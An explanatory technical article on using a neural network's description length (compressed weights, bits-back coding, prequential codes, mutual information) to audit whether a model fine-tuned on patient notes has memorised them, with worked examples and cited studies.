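# Description length as a test for memorised training data in neural networks

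## The question and the ideas it rests on

The description length of a trained neural network is the number of bits needed to specify the network under a stated code. A network overfits when it does better on its training examples than on fresh examples from the same source. Since 2018, researchers have found that networks that overfit tend to have longer descriptions than networks that have learned a general rule. An auditor might be able to use this tendency to test for stored training data.

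A hospital might fine-tune an existing language model (train it further) on its patients' notes and then release the result. An auditor who has the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, wants to know whether they contain any of the notes.

The worry is realistic. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) continued the training of Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with about nine billion weights, on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 patients of small American family practices. They then prompted it with a patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice location. The model reproduced passages from that patient's notes word for word in 95.9% of its outputs. It reproduced very little when the prompt contained only public facts such as age, sex and occupation. How much memorised text the researchers found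 therefore depended heavily on what they already knew about the patients. An auditor who has the weights but not these patient details could prompt the same model and be falsely reassured.

Both of the usual tests for memorised training data depend on the tester knowing or guessing something about the records. Extraction means getting a model to output a training record that the tester did not supply, and membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. A test based on description length would instead measure how many bits it takes to describe the model. Storing patients' notes takes up room, so a model that has memorised them should need more bits than one that has only learned how doctors write and what tends to follow what in medicine. In its simplest form, this measurement doesn't require a patient's name or a guess at what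 the notes contain.

### Training loss, test loss and overfitting

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a score for how badly the network predicts. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. The average loss over the training examples is the training loss, and the average over fresh examples from the same source is the test loss. The generalisation gap, the usual measure of overfitting, is the test loss minus the training loss.

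Neither a network's training loss nor its size shows whether it has overfitted. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, demonstrated this with an image classifier of 1,649,402 parameters and the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. Trained on the true labels, without any of the usual measures against overfitting, the network got every training picture right and 85.75% of the test pictures. When the researchers trained the same architecture on random labels, it again got every training picture right, but only 9.78% of the test pictures, about what guessing would give. Random labels follow no rule, so the network can only have learned each picture's label individually.

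A classifier can fit every training label and still perform well on new data, which *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls benign interpolation. The paper also points out that noise limits how good this performance can be. If a fraction *q* of labels is noise that no classifier could predict, a classifier that fits every training label has a true error at least *q* higher than its training error, however much data it has seen.

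*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) defines memorisation as the rote storage of specific training data. Memorisation often occurs alongside overfitting, which is the difference between a model's average error on its training data and its average error on new data. An auditor who wants to know whether a model has stored one patient's notes is asking about memorisation, because those averages don't show whether a particular record was stored.

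### Codes and bits

A code gives every possible message its own string of 0s and 1s, called a codeword. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each one stops. For example, 0, 10 and 11 form a prefix code for three messages, but 0, 10 and 01 do not, because 01 begins with 0.

This requirement puts the codewords on a budget. A codeword of length *L* uses up every longer string that starts with it, which is a share 2<sup>−*L*</sup> of all strings, and the shares cannot add up to more than one. Probabilities obey the same constraint. An outcome of probability *p* can therefore have a share *p* of the budget, and that share buys a codeword of length −log<sub>2</sub> *p*. Four outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 get codewords of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and the average message costs 1.75 bits, where a code that ignored the probabilities would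 spend 2. If the outcomes do occur with these probabilities, no other choice of lengths has a lower average. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, builds the whole subject on this match between probabilities and code lengths. (Lengths may be fractions. A sender who encodes a long sequence as one message loses at most one bit to rounding.)

For example, if a date of birth is equally likely to be any day in a century, each day has a probability of about 1 in 36,500, and encoding the date takes about 15 bits.

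The usual loss of a classifier or language model is a code length. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) describe a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob, who both have the pictures and the same trained network. Only Alice has the labels, which she can send in −Σ log<sub>2</sub> *p*(label | picture) bits, where *p* is the probability the network assigns. That sum is the network's total loss on the data, measured in bits, so better predictions make the message shorter.

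No code can shorten most strings by much. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2<sup>*n*−*k*</sup> descriptions shorter than *n*−*k* bits, so any code shortens less than a fraction 2<sup>−*k*</sup> of the strings by more than *k* bits. If someone produces a string by tossing a fair coin, the chance of saving more than 20 bits on it is below one in a million, whatever its length. The argument requires the code to be fixed before the string appears, a condition Grünwald stresses. Otherwise, anyone could look at the string and choose a code that gives it the codeword "1".

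### Kolmogorov complexity

An ideal measure of description length would not depend on a clever choice of code. The closest is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a string and then halts. Ten thousand bits that repeat 0001 have low complexity because a one-line loop prints them. The digits of π look patternless, but a short program can print them too. The shortest program for ten thousand coin tosses will almost certainly contain the tosses and print them. A trained network also has a Kolmogorov complexity, since its weights are a file and a file is a string.

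The choice of programming language changes the length of a string's shortest description by at most a constant. Adding a compiler to a program in one language makes it a program in another, and the compiler's length is the same for every string. The constant matters little for very long strings, but when two descriptions differ by less than the length of a compiler, the choice of language can change which is shorter.

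The main problem is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give a short proof by contradiction. If such a program existed, one could use it to write another that takes a number *m*, goes through all strings in order, and prints the first whose complexity is at least *m*. This second program has a fixed length, say 10,000 bits, and writing down *m* takes about 2 log<sub>2</sub> *m* more bits. If *m* is one million, the program prints a string of complexity at least 1,000,000 from a description of roughly 10,040 bits, which is impossible.

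Kolmogorov complexity can only be approximated from above. A compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that prints the original, so their combined size is an upper bound on the original's complexity. A better compressor lowers the bound, but in general there is no way to tell how far it is from the true value. With neural networks the distance can be large. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) reports estimates 30 to 40 times smaller than those from bzip2, a general-purpose compressor. Part of the difference arises because the paper's method is lossy, so it may change the weights as long as the network's loss hardly changes. A lossless compressor has to preserve every digit of the weights, including random digits left over from the network's starting values and from chance events in training.

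### The minimum description length principle

Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle, from 1978, gives up on the shortest possible program and works with codes whose lengths one can calculate. It selects the model that minimises

L(model) + L(data | model),

where the first term is the number of bits that describe the model and the second is the number of bits that describe the data to someone who already has the model. Grünwald illustrates the trade with curves through a scatter of points. For any *n* points with distinct horizontal positions there is a polynomial of degree *n* − 1 that passes through all of them. It makes the second term tiny, but it has *n* coefficients to write down, and it typically misses new points by a wide margin. A straight line is cheap to state and leaves large errors to encode. The smallest sum usually lies at a curve in between.

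Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, calculated both terms for very small networks. One task was to predict strings of correctly matched parentheses, and the search began from a network that already did this perfectly. When the search minimised the sum, it kept a network of 113 bits that encoded the training strings in 1,544 bits, a total of 1,657. When it minimised only the data term, under a cap on network size, it moved to a network of 353 bits that encoded them in 1,506, a total of 1,859. The larger network did worse on test strings, with an average code length of 2.03 against 1.77. It also gave some valid continuations a probability of zero, so the researchers had to smooth its probabilities before they could compute a score.

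The model's probabilities determine the data term, but the model term depends on the code chosen for models. Abudy and colleagues write each weight as a fraction, so 0.1 has a short code (1/10) and the smaller number 0.02234 has a longer one (1117/50,000). In the binary format that computers normally use, 0.1 has no exact form. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude more generally that which individual models count as simple always depends on the encoding. This is a serious objection to treating a short description as a virtue in itself. For an auditor, it means only that a description length has to be interpreted relative to its code, and that the auditor should fix the code before looking at the model.

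### A lookup table for random labels

Suppose a dataset has 40,000 examples, each with a label drawn at random from 10 classes. A label costs log<sub>2</sub> 10, about 3.32 bits, so sending them all without any model takes

40,000 × log<sub>2</sub> 10 ≈ 133,000 bits.

Another possible model is a lookup table that lists the label of every example. Its training loss is zero, so once the table is sent, the labels take no more bits to send. But the table contains all 40,000 labels, which take 133,000 bits, plus a few for the instructions to read it. DeMoss and colleagues make the general point that such a model has moved the information without compressing anything.

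| | L(model) | L(data given model) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model, labels sent directly | 0 | 133,000 | 133,000 |
| Lookup table | 133,000 | 0 | 133,000 |

Blier and Ollivier prove that no model can compress random labels by much. Any code, even one that uses the inputs, needs at least *n* log<sub>2</sub> *K* − δ − 1 bits, except with probability 2<sup>−δ</sup>, where *n* is the number of examples and *K* the number of classes. Setting δ = 20 shows that the chance of saving more than 21 bits on the 40,000 labels is less than one in a million. The same limit applies to a neural network that fits all the labels, because the labels can be recovered from the network and the inputs. Its description must therefore be at least about 133,000 bits long, whatever its architecture. If the labels had followed a rule that takes 2,000 bits to state, a network could have fitted them just as well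 with a description of about that length.

The size of the weight file doesn't show whether a network has memorised its training data. At the usual 32 bits per weight, the classifier of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues takes up 52.8 million bits whether it was trained on true or random labels. The 50,000 random labels account for 166,000 of those bits, about a third of one percent. Small weights don't rule out memorisation either. Abudy and colleagues note that a network could in principle store an entire corpus in the digits of a single weight.

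Patient notes contain both kinds of data. Ronaghi and colleagues prompted their model with a patient's appointment details and found that 36% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) it reproduced from the patient's notes were template text, such as section headings and standard negative findings. Once a model has learned the template, producing this text takes almost no extra bits. A date of birth or a telephone number is much more like a random label.

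### What an audit signal must do

If the auditor compresses the hospital's model to two billion bits, that figure is useless until the auditor knows what the same procedure gives for models that do not hold the notes but are otherwise alike. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) sets out the logic for the related problem of proving that a developer trained a model on someone's data. The investigator computes a statistic from the model and raises an alarm if it falls in a chosen range. Over training runs, the false positive rate is the probability of an alarm when the developer trained the model without the data, and the true positive rate is the probability of an alarm when the data were included. For the hospital's auditor, the statistic would be the description length, and the positive cases would have to be models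 that hold the notes, since a model can train on a record and retain nothing of it.

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained a model on the coded hospital histories of 228,508 patients. They gave it the opening of a history, just long enough to single out one patient with a later diagnosis of depression, and let it continue. At its best checkpoint, the model produced the diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations for patients in the training data and 16.8% for patients outside it. Without this comparison, an auditor could have mistaken the first result for 982 disclosures of training data.

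The same researchers also checked that their audit could detect memorisation. They gave every patient a random tag, A or B, which no medical knowledge could predict, and trained a second model on the tagged histories. They measured how well it recovered the tags on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for the others. A network that they had deliberately overfitted to 1,000 patients scored 1.000 for those patients and 0.500 for others. Without that last network, a score near 0.5 could have meant either that memorisation was weak or that the audit was too insensitive to detect it. A description-length test needs the same check on models known to have memorised records.

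The false positive rate has to be low as well as known. If ten of 1,000 released models hold patient notes, a test that catches all ten but also flags 5% of the clean models raises about 60 alarms, about 50 of them false. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would raise about one false alarm. For this reason, Carlini, Chien and colleagues argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) that researchers should judge membership tests by how many true members they find at false positive rates of 0.1% or less. Most earlier tests, which had been judged by average accuracy, did poorly by that standard.

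Establishing such a rate requires clean models, and other records are a poor substitute for them. Zhang, Das and colleagues construct a case in which a model that never saw a certain record has a low loss on it half the time, because of randomness in training, but always has a high loss on every other unseen record. An investigator who calibrates the test on those other records will estimate a false positive rate of zero, when the true rate is one half. Using other records is even less workable for description length, because it is a single number for the whole model. To measure how much that number varies by chance, an investigator has to train more models in the same way without the notes.

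## Ways to count the bits in a trained network

An auditor measuring the bits in the hospital's model first has to decide which bits to count, and the choice can change the answer by a factor of thousands. Blier and Ollivier compared several ways of sending the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 along with a network that predicts them. The message takes at least 428 million bits if every weight is written at 32 bits, and at least 14 million if the network is compressed. A prequential code, which never sends the weights, takes 45,300 bits. All three figures are for networks that classified about 93% of the test pictures correctly.

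### The weight file and its lossless compression

The raw file size is the number of weights multiplied by the number of bits used to store each one. For example, a network with 1,000 weights stored at 32 bits each has a raw size of 32,000 bits, both before and after training.

The lossless compressed size is the length of the file a given compressor produces when the original must be recoverable bit for bit. For neural networks, nearly all of the saving comes from the exponent, the part of a stored number that gives the power of two setting its size. Many language models store their weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the mantissa (the digits that place the number between two powers of two). Most weights in a network are of similar size, so they share a few exponents. Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *ZipServ* that seven of the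 256 possible exponents covered more than 95% of the weights in three large language models. A code with short codewords for the common exponents needs only 2.57 to 2.74 bits per exponent, which reduces each weight from 16 bits to about 10.6 on average.

The sign and mantissa of each weight hardly compress. *NeuralZip* (Bravo, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) measured close to one full bit of information in the sign and about 6.97 bits in the seven-bit mantissa. In the paper's tests, an existing compressor for model weights, ZipNN, reduced Google's Gemma 3 1B from 2.00 to 1.33 gigabytes.

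Random numbers compress about as well as trained weights. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculated in *LCT* that draws from a bell curve, rounded to BF16, take 10.464 bits each, including 2.545 for the exponent. In Nemotron-H-8B, a trained language model, they measured 2.58 to 2.70 bits per exponent. The lossless size therefore reflects how widely the weights are spread and hardly anything of what the network has learned. If the invented network's exponents are equally predictable, each weight shrinks from 32 bits to roughly 26.6 (1 for the sign, 23 for the mantissa and 2.6 for the exponent), and the file shrinks to about 26,600 bits.

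### Compression within a loss tolerance

Most of those 26,600 bits record digits that the network could do without. The lossy description length leaves such digits out. For a network *w*, a code with lengths *L* and a loss tolerance ε, it is

*D*<sub>ε</sub>(*w*) = the smallest *L*(*v*) among all networks *v* with loss(*v*) ≤ loss(*w*) + ε.

Nobody can search through all networks *v*, so an auditor compresses the network further and further until the loss has risen by ε, and takes the last size as an upper bound. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) defines compressibility by this procedure.

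Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, describe a format that fits most such compressors. It lists the positions of the nonzero weights, a codebook of the values they may take, and an index into the codebook for each of them. Suppose that the auditor can set 900 of the invented network's weights to zero and round the other 100 to 16 shared values, and that the loss stays within the tolerance. The description then has these parts:

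| Part | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the nonzero weights | log<sub>2</sub> of the number of ways to choose 100 places from 1,000 | about 464 |
| Indices | 100 × 4 | 400 |
| Codebook | 16 × 32 | 512 |
| Total | | about 1,376 |

(The receiver has to know in advance that there are 100 nonzero weights. Sending that number as well would add about ten bits.)

The tolerance strongly affects the total. If a slightly larger ε allowed a codebook of eight values, the indices would take 300 bits and the codebook 256, bringing the total to about 1,020 bits. A lossy description length is therefore meaningful only if the auditor states the tolerance, the compressor and the data used to measure the loss.

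### Paying only for the precision a network needs

Rounding every weight to the same codebook is a crude way to save precision, since some weights matter more than others. Bits-back coding takes this into account. It uses two probability distributions over weights. Alice and Bob agree on the first, the prior α, before either has seen the training labels. The second, the posterior β, covers a range of weight settings that perform about as well as the trained ones, for instance the trained weights plus some random noise. The cost of the network is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

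KL(β‖α) = the average of log<sub>2</sub> β(*w*) − log<sub>2</sub> α(*w*) over weights *w* drawn from β.

To achieve this code length, Alice needs a second, unrelated message to send. She uses its bits in place of coin tosses to pick *w* from β, which takes −log<sub>2</sub> β(*w*) bits. She sends *w* with the code for the prior, in −log<sub>2</sub> α(*w*) bits, and then uses *w* to encode the labels. Once Bob has decoded the labels, he can repeat Alice's training, work out β, and recover the bits she used to pick *w*. He has then received that part of the second message without Alice sending it separately, so she can subtract those bits from the total.

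For example, suppose a weight's prior is spread evenly over 2<sup>32</sup> possible values, and the network performs equally well with any of 2<sup>27</sup> neighbouring values. Sending one of them takes 32 bits, but Bob recovers 27 bits of the other message, so the net length is 5 bits. If all 1,000 weights of the invented network had this much slack independently of each other, the whole network would take 5,000 bits. If β allowed only a single setting, Bob would recover no bits and the net length would be the ordinary code length, −log<sub>2</sub> α(*w*).

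Zhou and colleagues calculated such a saving for an image classifier they had already pruned and rounded. Its compressed size was 452 KiB. Adding as much noise to the remaining weights as the classifier could tolerate reduced the description length by 102 KiB, to 350 KiB.

The same KL divergence appears in PAC-Bayes theorems, which limit how far a network's error on new data is likely to exceed its training error. The limit grows roughly with the square root of KL(β‖α)/*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples. These theorems require a prior that does not depend on the training data. In the hospital's case, a prior centred on the public base model would qualify if the model's developer had not trained it on the notes.

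If α is uniform over all permitted weight settings and β is uniform over a region of acceptable ones, the cost is the logarithm of the total volume divided by the volume of the region. Urdshals and colleagues use this ratio as a code length, with a region that contains every setting whose predictions stay within a fixed KL divergence of the target's. (The rate at which the region shrinks as the limit tightens gives their learning coefficient, a measure of model complexity.)

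### File bits and function bits

The refund covers slack around one set of weights, but very different weights can compute exactly the same function. Suppose the invented network has 19 inputs, 50 hidden units and one output, which makes 50 × 20 = 1,000 weights. Reordering the hidden units, along with the weights attached to them, doesn't change any output. There are 50! orderings, about 2<sup>214</sup>, so 214 of the file's bits only record the order.

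This is a small part of 32,000, and the share is even smaller in wide networks. Bernstein and Yue (2021) explain in *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* that the number of weights grows with the square of a network's width *d*, while the bits that record the order of the units grow only about as fast as *d* log *d*.

Leftovers from the random starting weights take up much more room. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with billions of weights trained on only a few examples. The network must have a short description, because a program could generate the starting weights from a seed and repeat the training. But its weights are typically not mostly zero or close to a simple matrix pattern, and a compressor can round them only so far before the outputs change. After pruning and rounding, the file's length would therefore depend mainly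 on the number of weights. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that the size of directly stored weights can greatly overstate the information in them, especially for large models trained on little data.

A fine-tuned model has a similar problem, because most of the information in its file comes from the base model. If the base model is public, the auditor can treat it as known and count only the bits needed to specify the changes fine-tuning made.

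Another way is to count the bits in the function the network computes. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) uses the function's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Reordering hidden units, or making any other change to the file that doesn't affect the outputs, leaves this length unchanged. Like the Kolmogorov complexity of a string, it is uncomputable.

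Bernstein and Yue use a more tractable count. If an architecture has *N* possible weight settings, of which *K* fit every training label, they define the information content of a typical solution as log *N* − log *K*. With *N* = 2<sup>32,000</sup> and *K* = 2<sup>31,000</sup>, it is 1,000 bits. This is also a description length. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on a random number generator, and Alice draws weight settings from it until one fits the labels, which takes about 2<sup>1,000</sup> draws. She can then describe the weights to Bob by sending only the number of the successful draw, which fits in 1,010 bits more than 99.9% of the time. Nobody could carry this out, but the scheme shows that weights that look like noise can have a short description. The figure applies to a typical solution for a given architecture and training set, and training may have produced an untypical one.

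Shaw and colleagues proved that some codes for the weights of transformer encoders come close to the Kolmogorov ideal. Transformers are the architecture behind current language models, and the encoder version reads a whole input and classifies it. As the number of layers and the length of the input grow, the shortest total description of any dataset (model plus labels) comes within a constant of the best that any program could achieve, and the constant does not depend on the dataset. The proof converts programs into transformer weights and gives each converted transformer a codeword as long as its program. The code assigns every other weight setting a probability of zero, so an ordinarily trained network has no codeword.

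The researchers also built a more practical objective, with a flexible prior made of several bell curves. On a small algorithmic task, it favoured a simple hand-built solution, but standard training methods did not find such a solution from a random start. The work shows that better codes for weights are possible, but it doesn't yet give auditors a way to measure a model that somebody else has trained.

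### The prequential code and its regret

Instead of describing the weights, Alice can describe the training that produced them. Besides the inputs, she and Bob now share the architecture, the starting weights and the exact training procedure. She divides the labels into blocks and sends the first block with equal probabilities for all classes. Both of them train the network on that block. Alice encodes the second block with the probabilities that this network assigns, both train again on everything sent so far, and so on to the end. The prequential code length is the total:

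*L*<sub>preq</sub> = Σ −log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>before</sub>(label | input),

where *p*<sub>before</sub> is the network trained only on the blocks before the one that contains the label. Bob ends up with all the labels and, because he has repeated every step, with the trained network as well.

The regret is the prequential code length minus the code length of the same labels under the final network:

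*R* = *L*<sub>preq</sub> − Σ −log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>final</sub>(label | input).

Suppose eight yes-or-no labels are split into four blocks of two. If each label takes 1 bit in the first block, then 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 bits in the later blocks as the network improves, the prequential code length is 5.2 bits. If the final network encodes each label in 0.1 bits, all eight take 0.8 bits, and the regret is the difference, 4.4 bits.

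The regret rises when a network memorises labels that it could not have predicted. In the lookup-table example, the 40,000 labels are random, so the earlier ones don't help predict the later ones and the prequential code saves no bits on average. A final network that has memorised all the labels encodes them in almost no bits, so its regret is at least about as large as the lookup table. If the network instead gives every possible label equal probability throughout training, the two terms cancel and the regret is zero.

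Researchers often use the regret as the description length of the final network. Qiu and colleagues object that this is only a heuristic, since no procedure turns a message of *R* bits back into the network. Finzi and colleagues give a reason in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. The regret is the difference between two upper bounds, and such a difference needn't be an upper bound on anything.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, support part of this reading with a proof. They show that the average regret is at least as large as the average description length of the trained weights, under a code matched to the weights that the training procedure tends to produce. The theorem requires the final network to give the training labels at least as much probability as would an observer who knew the procedure and inferred the labels from the weights. Yang and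 colleagues note that this condition fails under strong memorisation, because the weights then nearly determine the labels. The theorem therefore may not apply to the cases that an auditor is looking for.

Requential coding, proposed by Qiu and colleagues, produces a true code for a network. It trains a "student" network on examples that the student itself generates, while a "teacher" network, usually one that is learning from real data, selects which of them to use. The sender transmits only these selections, and the receiver can use them to rebuild the student exactly. The number of bits for each selection is roughly the KL divergence between teacher and student, so it is small when the two already agree. The code length depends neither on the number of weights nor on how unpredictable the data are. However, the code describes the student, which only approximates the teacher. Its length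 also never falls during training, so it still includes anything that the student learned and later forgot.

### Information about the training set

None of these counts says how many of a network's bits came from the training data. Mutual information is the standard measure of that. Let *S* be a training set drawn at random from some source, and let *W* be the weights that the training procedure returns for it. The entropy *H*(*W*) is the average of −log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*w*), where *p*(*w*) is the probability that the procedure ends at the weights *w*. The conditional entropy *H*(*W*|*S*) is the uncertainty about the weights that remains for someone who knows the training set, because of random starting values or a random order of examples. The mutual information is the difference:

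*I*(*S*;*W*) = *H*(*W*) − *H*(*W*|*S*).

Computers store weights with finite precision, so *W* has finitely many possible values and all of these quantities are finite. Yang and colleagues point out that *I*(*S*;*W*) can be infinite if the weights are real numbers and training has no randomness.

1. The conditional entropy of a discrete variable is never negative, so *I*(*S*;*W*) ≤ *H*(*W*). The two are equal when the training set fully determines the weights.

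2. In a prefix code with lengths *L*(*w*), the shares 2<sup>−*L*(*w*)</sup> add up to some number *Z* that is at most 1. Dividing each share by *Z* gives a probability distribution *q*, and *L*(*w*) = −log<sub>2</sub> *q*(*w*) − log<sub>2</sub> *Z*. Averaging over *W* and subtracting the entropy gives E[*L*(*W*)] − *H*(*W*) = KL(*p*‖*q*) − log<sub>2</sub> *Z*. A KL divergence is never negative, and neither is −log<sub>2</sub> *Z*, so *H*(*W*) ≤ E[*L*(*W*)].

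Together they give

*I*(*S*;*W*) ≤ *H*(*W*) ≤ E[*L*(*W*)].

Suppose a procedure returns one of four networks, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so the entropy is 1.75 bits. The mutual information between the network and the training set is 1.75 bits if the training set determines which network is returned, but zero if a random seed does, even though the four files and their codewords are the same in both cases. A long description can therefore come entirely from sources other than the data.

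All three terms in the inequality are averages over the training sets that the source might have produced, so they are properties of a training procedure. A procedure that ignores its data and always returns the same 32,000-bit file has zero entropy and zero mutual information. Zhou and colleagues' theorem on overfitting also applies to a training procedure. It treats the classifier as a random result of a random training set, and gives a lower bound on the classifier's entropy in terms of the number of training examples and the expected training and test errors. An auditor with one model can measure only *L*(*w*) for that model, which may be far from the average.

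A variant called conditional mutual information is finite even when the weights are real numbers. Yang and colleagues describe a set-up in which a researcher pools 2*n* examples, randomly assigns half of them to training, and asks how many bits the weights reveal about the assignment to someone who has the whole pool. The answer can't exceed the number of bits in the assignment. This is similar to membership inference, but it concerns the average behaviour of a procedure.

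### What each measure requires

Suppose the hospital's auditor has the released weights and some medical notes from elsewhere, but not the hospital's own notes or any record of the training.

| Measure | What it describes | What it needs | Can the auditor compute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw file size | One network | Weights | Yes |
| Lossless compressed size | One network | Weights | Yes |
| Lossy description length | One network | Weights, and data on which to measure the loss | Yes, but only with the loss on other notes |
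| Bits-back cost, KL(β‖α) | One network with noise added | Weights, data on which to measure the loss, and a prior that does not depend on the training data | Yes, with the same restriction |
| Prequential code length | One training run | Training data, starting weights and the training procedure | No |
| Regret | One training run | The same, and the final weights | No |
| Requential code length | A student copy of a network | A teacher and a new training run | In principle, with the released model as the teacher |
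| Mutual information, *I*(*S*;*W*) | A training procedure | Many training sets from the source, and a training run on each | No |
| Conditional mutual information | A training procedure | Training data pooled with as many held-out examples, and many training runs | No |

The restriction on the lossy measures is serious because the details of one patient's notes help a model predict those notes but may do little for its predictions on anyone else's. An auditor who checks the loss only on other notes could therefore compress the stored details away, see no rise in the loss, and report a short description for a model that had memorised them. Checking the loss on the hospital's own notes would prevent this, but the auditor would then need access to those records, which a description-length test was supposed to make unnecessary.

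Finzi and colleagues recommend the prequential estimate for developers who already have the loss curve from an expensive training run. If the hospital recorded the loss on each batch of notes before the model first trained on that batch, it only has to run the final model over the notes once more to calculate the regret. An outside auditor would have to trust those records or repeat the training.

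## Evidence that overfitting lengthens the description

Zhou and colleagues first claimed that overfitting lengthens a network's description, and supported the claim with two theorems and an experiment on image classifiers. Four other groups have tracked some measure of description length while networks learned or memorised. Most of their results support the claim, but only some come from an actual count of bits.

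### The bound for compressed networks

Zhou and colleagues began with the converse: a network with a short description is unlikely to overfit much. They fix a code for networks before seeing the training data, and give each network a prior probability that roughly halves with every extra bit in its codeword. A PAC-Bayes theorem then limits the network's error on new data. If the network makes no mistakes on its *n* training examples and has a description of *D* bits, the limit is approximately

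error on new data ≤ 1 − 2<sup>−*D*/*n*</sup>,

and it holds for at least 95% of the training sets that the source could produce. (The exact formula has some small extra terms and allows for training errors.)

Zhou and colleagues applied the theorem to LeNet-5, an early image classifier with 431,000 weights, trained on the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST. They removed all but 1.5% of the weights, rounded the rest to a codebook of 16 values per layer, and subtracted the bits that bits-back coding recovers. This left a description of 6.23 KiB, about 51,000 bits, or 0.85 bits per training image. For a description of that length, the approximate formula limits the error rate to 45%, close to the 46% they report, compared with 90% for random guessing.

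Zhou and colleagues' second test used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and MobileNet, a classifier designed for phones. With a description of 350 KiB, the theorem guarantees an error below 96.5% for the network's first guess and below 89% for its top five guesses. Random guessing would give 99.9% and 99.5%. No earlier bound had beaten random guessing on ImageNet, but these limits are still very loose, since the pruned network got only about 40% of the validation photographs wrong. They estimate that a tight bound would need a description of about 30 KiB.

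An auditor can also solve the formula for *D*, which gives the shortest description that an overfitted network is likely to have:

*D* ≥ *n* log<sub>2</sub>(1 / (1 − error on new data)).

Suppose a network fits 40,000 training labels perfectly but gets 90% of new labels wrong. The minimum length of its description is then about 133,000 bits, as long as a lookup table for 40,000 random labels. If the network gets only 10% of new labels wrong, the minimum falls to about 6,100 bits.

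This version of the claim applies to individual networks, as an auditor needs, and holds for any code the auditor fixes in advance. But it only sets a minimum description length. For a network with 60,000 training images and a 10% error on new ones, that minimum is about 9,100 bits, whereas LeNet-5 took up 51,000 bits after heavy compression. A network could therefore overfit by ten percentage points without its measured description having to grow, if the compressor had left that many spare bits.

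### Why a procedure that overfits has high entropy

The second theorem, Theorem 6.1 in the paper, shows that if a training procedure tends to overfit, the entropy of the classifiers it produces is at least *n* times a function of the expected training and test errors. The average code length is never below the entropy, so no code can give these classifiers short descriptions on average.

The proof uses a set-up similar to the one for conditional mutual information. A researcher draws *n* pairs of examples and tosses a fair coin for each pair to decide which example goes into the training set. The tosses contain *n* bits of information. The researcher then trains a classifier and gives the classifier and all the pairs to someone who did not see the tosses.

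That person can test the classifier on the first example of each pair. An overfitted classifier makes fewer mistakes on its training examples than on other examples, so a mistake suggests that the example was left out, and a correct answer is weaker evidence that it was included. The pairs alone contain no information about the tosses, so anything the person learns about the tosses must come from the classifier. The classifier's entropy must therefore be at least as large as the amount of information the person gains about them.

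Let *a* be the expected training error, *b* the expected test error and *m* = (*a* + *b*)/2 their average. Let *h*(*p*) be the entropy in bits of a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*. The bound is

*H*(classifier) ≥ *n* [1 − *m* *h*(*a*/(*a* + *b*)) − (1 − *m*) *h*((1 − *a*)/(2 − *a* − *b*))].

The fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*) is the probability that a misclassified example was in the training set, and (1 − *a*)/(2 − *a* − *b*) is the same probability for a correctly classified one. If the training and test errors are equal, both fractions are one half, so each toss remains completely uncertain and the bound is zero.

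With no training errors and a test error of 90%, the bound is 0.76 bits per example, or about 30,300 bits for 40,000 examples. With a test error of 10%, it is 0.052 bits per example, or about 2,100 bits. Both totals are well below the 133,000 and 6,100 bits from the compression bound, partly because the proof counts only the information the classifier contains about the coin tosses. That is at most one bit per example, while a random label with ten possible values contains 3.32 bits.

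The theorem assumes that the procedure ignores the order of the examples and that the sets of possible examples and classifiers are discrete. It assumes nothing about neural networks, so the same bound holds for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training set.

### Pruning networks trained on false labels

To test the claim on real networks, Zhou and colleagues took 40,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 and gave a varying share of them random labels. They trained ResNet-56, an image classifier with 56 layers, on each version without a penalty on large weights. The network reached 100% training accuracy every time, but it did worse on new pictures as the share of random labels grew.

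Random labels let a researcher vary the overfitting while keeping the training accuracy the same. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why networks' ability to fit such labels was surprising. Random labels force a high error on new data, and if training could only reach simple networks, the training error should have been high too.

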